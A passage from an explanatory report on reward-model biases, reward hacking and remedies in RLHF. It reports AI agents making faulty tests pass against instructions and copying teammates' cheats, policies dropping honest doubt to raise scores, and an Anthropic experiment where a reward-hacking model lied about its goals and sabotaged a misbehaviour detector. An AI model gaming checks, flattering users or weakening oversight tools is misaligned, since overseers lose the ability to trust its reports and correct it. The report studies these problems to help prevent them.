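| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |

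The old model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it strongly favoured padded answers. All four recent models are biased against length, and sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Raters tend to favour longer answers, so this bias didn't come from them. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

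On most of the benchmarks, the recent models nearly always scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one, even though doubt would have been appropriate. A policy trained against such a reward model could raise its score by dropping honest expressions of doubt. The tests also found smaller biases towards options in particular positions, such as the first in a list.

Fein and colleagues reduced several of these biases without retraining. They averaged the network's internal activity over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and treated the result as a "length direction". Removing the activity along this direction just before the final layer raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers from 56% to 76%. The equivalent correction for hedging cut the average loss from 23 points to almost nothing. Overall accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed.

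The correction worked less well on sycophancy. On one set of factual questions, it lowered the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with a user's wrong answer from 27% to 23%. But when the user was right and the reward model had been wrong, the rate at which it sided with the user fell from 70% to 28%. Agreement with a user is often good evidence that an answer is correct, so the network seems to represent the bias and the useful signal in much the same way.

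The reward models also favoured or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and measured how much more probable each was under one language model than under nine others. This measure's correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of language model and reward model, equivalent to 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers. They suspect that reward models learn to recognize the styles of the models that wrote much of their training data. If so, a policy could increase its reward by imitating one of those styles.

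Most of these tests used questions with a checkable answer, and none involved training a policy, so they don't show how much of each bias a finished chatbot would acquire. They also cover only biases that someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts without a list of suspected biases and has a program propose explanations for a reward model's choices, then test them on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one 7-billion-parameter model, it identified six possible ways to raise the score, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and attaching numbers to uncertainty.

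## Does it matter that the optimizer has no norms or shame?

Some current reward models give lower scores to answers that admit doubt, even when doubt is appropriate. Students graded this way might learn to bluff, but many would feel uneasy and some would refuse. The training algorithm feels no unease. But the language model has learned from human writing what people think about lying and cheating, and it may decline to do either. The algorithm's lack of shame therefore matters most where training can override what the model learned from people.

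### The optimizer and the policy

The optimizer is the rule that computes the network's new weights from the sampled answers, their advantages and the gradients of their log-probabilities. The policy is the model with those weights. The optimizer only does arithmetic, whereas a policy can report a broken test or refuse to fake a result.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what this means for honesty. For an honest answer h and a dishonest answer c to the same prompt,

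$$\frac{\pi^*(h)}{\pi^*(c)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}\; e^{\,(r_h - r_c)/\beta}$$

Suppose one answer about the cold says that the model hasn't consulted any medical guidelines, and the other falsely says that it has. If both score 1 and the reference model gives them the same probability, the right-hand side equals 1, so the answers remain equally likely. The policy gradient also treats both answers the same, because it multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, and the advantages are equal.

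The two updates may still have different side effects. All prompts share the same weights, so reinforcing one invented consultation may make the policy more likely to invent things on other prompts. But the honest answer can become the more likely one on this prompt only if the evaluator scores it higher or the reference model already gives it a higher probability.

### What restrains people

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little. Economists had long assumed that people would misreport private information whenever they benefited from it.

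In these experiments, a person makes a random draw in private, for example by rolling a die, and reports the result. Some results pay more than others. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but the researchers know how often each result should come up, so they can measure how far a group's reports depart from honest ones. The data cover 44,390 people in 47 countries. Abeler and colleagues found that people gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment were $1 and honest reports would earn 50 cents on average, people would typically take home about 62 cents. They showed similar restraint when payments were up to 500 times larger and when they repeated the decision up to 50 times.

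To find out why, the researchers ran four new tests with more than 1,600 people and compared the results with the predictions of many theories. The two theories that survived both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In a simple version, a person weighs the payment against two costs:

$$U \;=\; \text{payment} \;-\; c\,[\text{lied}] \;-\; s\,P(\text{lied} \mid \text{report})$$

Here c is a fixed cost of lying, and s is the cost of looking like a liar, which is multiplied by how probable a lie seems given the report. Suppose a lie would gain 40 cents, and c and s are both 30 cents. If half the people who report the winning result are lying, the total cost is 30 + 15 = 45 cents, so honesty is the better choice. If only a fifth are lying, the total cost is 30 + 6 = 36 cents, which is less than the lie would gain.

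When researchers in one test raised the true share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, which made a winning report less suspicious, the share of people who lied for gain rose by almost 30 percentage points. People also exaggerated less when a computer recorded their draw.

The training objective has no counterpart to c or s unless developers put one in the reward. Suppose a language model plays this game with a die, and its reward rises evenly from 0 for reporting a one to 1 for reporting a six. After rolling a one, the reference model tells the truth 95% of the time and makes each of the five possible false reports 1% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy still tells the truth 91% of the time. At β = 0.1, it reports a six 86% of the time and tells the truth less than 0.4% of the time.

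People don't always restrain themselves either, especially when their careers depend on a measure. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago school records for unexpected swings in test scores combined with suspicious patterns of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously, for instance by altering pupils' answers, in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected the rate of cheating.

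These findings are compatible, since most people may resist a temptation while a minority gives in, and that minority may grow as the stakes rise. The laboratory studies also don't train anyone. Fifty repetitions give a person some practice at lying, but no one adjusts their brain after each report to make the better-paid reports more likely.

### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes that people follow norms even when nobody is watching because the human brain has an innate drive called Approval Reward. This drive makes it feel good to be with someone who is pleased with us, much as eating feels good when we are hungry. It then generalizes from real encounters to imagined ones, so someone who finds a wallet on an empty street can feel proud of returning it by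 picturing what a friend would think. Byrnes suspects that most people receive these reward signals thousands of times a day.

The theory would explain both deterrents in the lying experiments, since a person can dread a real observer's suspicion and an imagined observer's disapproval. But those experiments can't show whether the drive is innate or a habit learned in childhood, and Byrnes's account of the brain circuit behind it is a hypothesis.

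Rewarding a machine for following rules may not produce the same pride. Byrnes predicts that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following a rule, the robot would come to want people to *notice* it following rules, which is compatible with breaking them in secret. In people, the reward also depends on what they are thinking, so a hidden violation can feel bad while it is happening. Reward functions in reinforcement learning almost always depend on outward behaviour. A reward model that is given only the finished answer scores a convincing false claim to have consulted the guidelines the same as a true one.

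Language models complicate this contrast because they learn by imitating people. Byrnes accepts that they behave in some ways as if they had Approval Reward. Some researchers find this reassuring, while others expect the resemblance to break down as models grow more powerful. Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of system and, mainly for that reason, takes no side.

Readers raised several objections in the comments on the post. One doubted that the idea is precise enough to test. Byrnes uses it to explain why people save up for a car, saying they feel proud of saving, but this reader thought other drives explained it better. Another argued that people are ruthless, and that only someone with a naive idea of how to gain power would see them as kind. A third pointed out that people often treat outsiders callously.

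A more practical objection is that a system might game its own sense of approval. One commenter reported doing this by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose. They said they then began to feel proud of selfish acts, which they had almost never felt before. This is a single anecdote, but it is an example of a blind spot in an internal evaluator. Byrnes agreed, in reply to a similar worry, that Approval Reward might well fail in a very capable AI.

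Byrnes also explained why people might have evolved to care about approval for its own sake. A perfect planner could do without this drive and behave well whenever that was beneficial, but people plan badly, and the drive spares them from working out each time whether good behaviour will benefit them. Planning alone is a poor substitute for an innate drive. Byrnes notes that people who can't feel pain, for example, are often careless about injuries although they know the consequences. The drawback of the drive is that people sometimes behave well when it doesn't benefit them, but that same property would make shame useful in a model under training.

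The wish for approval can also work against honesty. People flatter their hosts and keep quiet about a friend's mistakes to be liked. A model that has learned human norms has learned these too, and they may encourage sycophancy even while other norms discourage fraud.

### How much reward it takes to override a norm

The norms that a model learned from text make cheating rarer at the start of training, and the KL penalty gives that starting point lasting influence. If the reference model cheats with probability q and cheating scores d points more than honest work, cheating becomes the more common choice in the optimal policy when

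$$d \;>\; \beta \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The table shows how large the gap in score has to be.

| How often the reference model cheats | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

Suppose a programming test gives 1 point for passing and 0 for failing, and the model can pass only by cheating. At β = 0.1, the reward overrides a norm that the model breaks once in 10,000 attempts, but not one that it breaks once in a million. At β = 0.05, it overrides every norm in the table. The reward gap needed to override a norm grows only with the logarithm of how rarely the model breaks it, so at β = 0.1, making a cheat 100 times rarer raises that gap by just 0.46 points.

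Very strong norms also help by making a cheat so rare that the policy never samples it, so training can't reinforce it. Without a KL penalty, this is the only lasting protection that the starting point offers, because nothing in the objective discourages a cheat that increases reward once the policy has sampled it.

The penalty protects against blatant violations much better than against subtle ones. If the reference model expresses doubt in only half of the answers where it should, a policy that never expresses doubt incurs a penalty of at most β ln 2, or 0.07 points at β = 0.1. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the difference in reward can easily outweigh that. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. If the reference model invents sources in 10% of its answers, the penalty discourages lowering that rate as well as raising it.

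Developers can add something like a penalty for lying by rewarding honesty directly. Suppose cheating gains 1 point, but a checker catches 40% of cheats at random and deducts 2 points for each. Cheating still gains an average of 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 points. But if the reference model cheats once in 10,000 attempts and β is 0.1, the cheating rate rises only to about 7 in 10,000. Without the checker, it would rise to 69%. An unreliable checker can therefore be enough if the model starts out with fairly strong norms. But a real checker tends to miss the same kinds of cheat every time, and it provides no protection against those.

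In an Anthropic experiment, reward overrode a model's norms, but the norms still affected the outcome. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also gave users false accounts of its goals, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. RLHF only partly fixed this, making the model behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

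The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training. When the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking, the wider misbehaviour increased. When they allowed it, most of that misbehaviour disappeared. The Decoder reports the researchers' explanation that a model with permission to cheat no longer connects cheating with deception and sabotage. The optimizer rewarded cheating under both sets of instructions, but the instructions changed what cheating meant in the policy's context, and so what else the policy learned from it.

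### One accepted cheat

A policy can also stop following its norms without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems where one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

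The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show how to pass a test that honest code can't. Both seem to contribute. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but the rate stayed high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats still cheated.

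Agents didn't need an example to cheat. After reading a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Showing lone agents a working cheat raised cheating only from 7% to 20%, whether or not the cheat came with the name of a teammate whose work had been accepted. The 94% figure therefore depends on the whole setting, including how the agents learned what the check would accept.

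Other agents could strengthen the norm too. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. Warnings did much less when the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat was sometimes short-lived. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, a planted cheat spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

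In the lying experiments, by contrast, Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about other people's reports by more than 20 percentage points, but the participants' own reports hardly changed. The design may explain this, because participants read about imaginary results and didn't see a colleague lie successfully. Vaid cites field research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had.

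All of these agents used released models with fixed weights, so the experiments test policies and don't show an optimizer reinforcing anything. They do suggest that a policy's low rate of cheating may hold only in the setting where it was measured, which matters for training because the sampled answers depend on the setting. Even at the lone agents' rate of 7%, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one cheat 69% of the time. If only cheats passed the check, training would have cheats to reinforce on most prompts.

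Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid doubts that the model lacked the skill to cheat, since it identified the problem every time. Vaid suggests alignment training may partly explain the difference. The result covers only one Anthropic model and one kind of task. Vaid also cites a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

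### How often the newest models cheat

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The results in the table come from the tracker, some directly and others through Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

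| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures mostly compare developers, so they are weak evidence of a trend over time. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is as recent as the GPT-6.2 models and cheated about 23 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Evidence of improvement between versions comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting around controls or making unauthorized transactions.

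Cheating rates are higher on a harder test, *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It covers ten categories of work, including mathematical research and coding, and gives agents planned opportunities to cheat when a task becomes difficult. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. By comparison, Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's 84 cases and in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

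Some of this spread comes from how a test counts cheating. In its software engineering category, *CheatBench* counts a task if the agent cheats on any recorded attempt. If three attempts are recorded, an agent that cheats on 4% of attempts would be counted as cheating on about 12% of tasks. *CheatBench* also warns that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities its designers had planned. Instructions also make a difference. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, told IT Brew that reminders such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating in check.

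All these rates describe finished policies. A developer can lower them by repairing tests that were easy to exploit, rewarding honest reports of failure or adding examples of honest work, but none of these changes gives the optimizer a norm. Suppose a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra does, were then trained on new tasks where cheating scores 1 and honest work scores 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would cheat 99.4% of the time.

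## What happens when developers correct one flaw?

Developers who find that a reward model overrates long answers can subtract points for length, and training will then produce shorter answers. But the correction also changes how other features that tend to accompany length are scored. Suppose a reference model expresses doubt in half its answers, which takes extra words. The reward model adds 0.2 points for the extra length and deducts 0.2 for the doubt, so answers with and without doubt score the same, and training leaves the rate at 50%. If developers then cancel the length bonus, answers that express doubt score 0.2 points lower than the others, and training makes them less common.

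If developers remove the reward for length, hedged answers score 0.2 lower than unhedged ones, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy hedges only 12% of the time. If they also subtract 0.2 points for the extra words, the rate falls to 2%. The answers get shorter, as the developers wanted, but they also sound more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for corrections that move a policy from one irrelevant feature to another without improving its answers.

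### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To test whether this happens in real training, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model for 600 steps, with a KL penalty. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each version with four random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, which requires written answers. On TriviaQA, they also had the models state how likely each answer was to be right.

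| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 to 43 points with the strongest penalty. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems and considered the correction successful.

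The gap widened mostly because accuracy fell, and higher confidence added only 4 points. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty removed hedges, which already lower reward-model scores, but they didn't test whether the reward model made the policy more confident. The hedges may have disappeared just because they take up words. The accuracy figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy and one reward model. They also measured sycophancy, which showed no consistent change.

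Correcting a lenient judge can have a similar side effect. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and another language model judged the answers. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At its default setting, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that a Llama model trained on its verdicts gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained with the answer key.

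The natural correction is to accept only answers that the judge is more confident in. When Yue and Vance made the judges accept only as many answers as the key did, training with two of the judges cut wrong answers to about a third with almost no loss in overall score. But Llama now refused to name some capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it had known before training. It refused 42% of them with the first judge and 38% with the second. A stricter setting raised the first judge's figure to 98%.

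Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered only twelve about such capitals, and at the stricter setting the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. Training hadn't erased the information, since Llama named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The KL penalty in these runs didn't prevent the refusals.

### What a fixed test cannot show

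Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. To see why that isn't enough, suppose that features such as length and confidence vary normally among the reference model's answers, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weight w_k on feature k. Training to the optimum shifts the average of feature j by

$$\Delta_j \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(j,k)\, w_k$$

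Removing the reward for length removes the term Cov(j, length) × w_length/β. The effect on any other feature j therefore depends on how j varies with length in the reference model's answers.

| In the reference model's answers | Length is unrelated to confidence | Longer answers are less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less accurate | Accuracy rises and confidence stays the same | Accuracy rises, but so does confidence |
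| Longer answers are more accurate | Accuracy falls and confidence stays the same | Accuracy falls and confidence rises |

The answers in a fixed test don't come from the reference model, so they don't reveal these covariances. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference models for which the same reward model, correction and test answers lead to four different outcomes: a clean success, a success with side effects, a plain loss of quality, and a substitution. Every statistic computed on the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if it uses each answer's true quality. Adding more questions or measuring more features on the same kind of test doesn't solve the problem.

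In a re-test on five reward models, a published correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to a set of chat prompts. But best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy of the selected answers on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

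Removing the "length direction" from a reward model's internal activity worked better. With four of the five reward models, the corrected version led to better chat answers than the uncorrected one. But the corrected AllenAI-Llama-8B selected answers that won only 46% of comparisons, even though the same kind of correction had greatly improved that model's accuracy on padded answers in a fixed test.

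Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success, though many may work well. With five of the methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them. Twelve others improved the quality of the trained model's answers, but their papers didn't report the side effects needed to rule out a substitution. The papers on the remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality. No one had measured the trained model's confidence.

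The proposed remedy is to optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare their answers. Best-of-N or a short training run is enough. Developers should measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with at least two starting models. They should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because the spread affects the strength of optimization. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison distinguishes the four outcomes if developers can measure true quality and have listed the relevant features, since changes in an unlisted feature can go unnoticed.

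In the planted-name experiment, Ferrara and colleagues modelled the annotators' preferences for both gender and race, and their correction removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused. When they modelled only one, the unlisted bias stayed in the policy, and the correction removed only part of the bias it was meant to remove.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Other countermeasures don't require developers to identify a specific flaw. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move when many scores push it the same way, and it keeps random sampling near answers that the reward model can score reliably. Early stopping has much the same effect, as the gold-model experiments showed. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training under a KL limit still maximizes the same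 flawed score, only over a smaller set of policies. It also notes that some recent large-scale training on reasoning tasks has dropped the penalty.

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true quality plus an error. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers has an error above 1,000 points, and one in a trillion has an error above a million. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed. A policy that gives the first kind of answer 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that gives the second kind once in 100,000 answers gains the same amount at a divergence of about 0.00015. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so a policy can earn a high reward and a tiny penalty without improving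 at all.

This trick doesn't work when errors are normally distributed. An error of 1,000 standard deviations is then so rare that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

The two reward models tested looked light-tailed. The best input found by a deliberate search would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 if the policy used it 1% of the time, at a divergence of 13. This is reassuring about extreme errors, but the other condition, that errors are independent of quality, probably doesn't hold. A reward model that overrates length makes larger errors on longer answers, and length is also related to quality. The theorem for heavy tails shows only that bad policies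 exist, and training would be unlikely to find one that relies on an exploit occurring once in a trillion answers.

In ordinary training a KL penalty helps, though other methods can do better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat reference answers 26.3% of the time before reinforcement learning and 52.8% after training with the penalty. For a half-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 12.8% to 16.9%. Gradient regularization, which favours policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when the weights change slightly, consistently did better than the penalty, most clearly with weaker reward models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking also beat a KL penalty.

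### Averaging several judges

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that each one makes by itself when it scores unfamiliar answers. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also proves that developers can't detect the judges' shared errors from their scores, just as they can't detect annotators' shared errors from their choices. Developers therefore need outside evidence, such as a check against known facts.

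The judges in the experiment on capitals came from different laboratories, but when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Yue and Vance then used a majority vote of five judges as the reward, and the two models they trained refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged four models' judgements of solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

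### Fresh labels and deliberate attacks

Another countermeasure is to collect new ratings of the current policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of collecting labels, refitting the reward model and training the policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round. With most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested.

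Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was safer than continuing from the latest policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The experiment used small models, and a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people, so it couldn't show how the method handles a blind spot that human raters share.

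Developers can also search for flaws before training exposes them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write answers that score well with one reward model and badly with another. The attacks succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

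In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as the losing side of new comparisons, then retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. RLHF could then run for three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before showing signs of reward hacking.

This method repairs the reward model through exploration, but the attacker looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it is likely to miss flaws they share. Disagreement also barely predicts the quality of ordinary answers. Its correlation with true quality was −0.05 on samples from the starting model, compared with −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

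### A penalty for agreement

The optimizer has no norm against flattery, but developers can put a cost on it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts the same amount from every agreeing answer to a prompt:

$$\lambda \;=\; \max\left(0,\;\beta \ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

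Here m is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, computed separately for those that agree and those that correct. In the antibiotics example at β = 0.1, the average is 7.4 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones, so the penalty is 0.2 and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%. The penalty never lowers agreement below its starting rate.

Average scores aren't enough to set the penalty. In the earlier example, one agreeing answer in 100 scores 3, the rest score 0, and corrections score 1. Agreement scores lower on average, but the formula still gives a penalty of about 1.5 points at β = 0.1.

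To apply the penalty, developers must detect whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees. If the detector misses the tenth of agreeing answers that accept the user's mistake without stating it, such as one that discusses the dose of amoxicillin, it misses 3% of the reference model's answers. With a penalty of 0.2 on the other agreeing answers, the missed ones replace open agreement and rise to 19% of answers at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.05. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit a detector's errors in this way. They didn't test their penalty, but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

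### Are exploits useful bug reports?

When developers notice an exploit, they learn what to repair, as happened with Cursor's fixes to Composer's reward. On a hopeful view, training tests evaluators unusually thoroughly, and repeated repairs leave fewer flaws for the next run. Results from relabelling and adversarial training support this view, since both methods made reward models harder to exploit.

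Developers may repair only the flaws they can see. How much this matters depends on how strongly they optimize. Suppose an evaluator has 100 flaws. For each flaw, one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers exploits it and earns one extra point. Developers would recognize 80 of these exploits if they saw them, and they repair those 80 flaws, so exploiting them no longer earns the extra point.

| | β = 1, before repairs | β = 1, after repairs | β = 0.2, before repairs | β = 0.2, after repairs |
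|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits developers recognize | 19% | 8% | 75% | 2% |
| Exploits they don't recognize | 5% | 5% | 19% | 75% |

The percentages are shares of the optimal policy's answers. With weak optimization, the repairs return the recognized exploits to about the reference model's rate of 8%, and the total share of exploits falls from 23% to 13%. With strong optimization, most of the recognized exploits' probability moves to the unrecognized ones, although the evaluator has far fewer flaws. Bug reports then almost stop, even though three-quarters of the answers exploit a remaining flaw. None of the countermeasures above changes how training assigns credit, so whatever still raises the score becomes more common.

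Lamparth and colleagues make a related argument that each correction can shift a bias that the next round then has to correct. Developers are more likely to notice the shift if they test the optimized policy with questions and judges that played no part in the repair. In the experiment on capitals, the model trained on the judge's verdicts withheld about as many known answers overall as one trained with random rejections, 25.5 per 100 questions versus 26.6. The refusals to name former states' capitals showed up only because Yue and Vance asked about 270 former states and compared the results with those for 65 present-day ones.

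## Do people misjudge models more after feedback training?

When training raises a score without improving the answers, people can still notice that the answers are bad, but they may not if training also makes mistakes harder to spot. In the most direct test of this, people accepted more wrong answers from the model after RLHF than before. But a later examination of the code found that, on one of the two tasks, the model and its reward model lacked the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

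### A test with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's work before and after training. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. For programming, they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

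The 35 judges of the question-answering task could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Reading a whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases they wrote. No judge knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

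The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the questions with PPO, using two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This score correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between judges. Actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the verdicts.

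Training hardly changed accuracy, but it changed the judges' verdicts much more. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. The programming model solved roughly 35% of the problems before training and barely improved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
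| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
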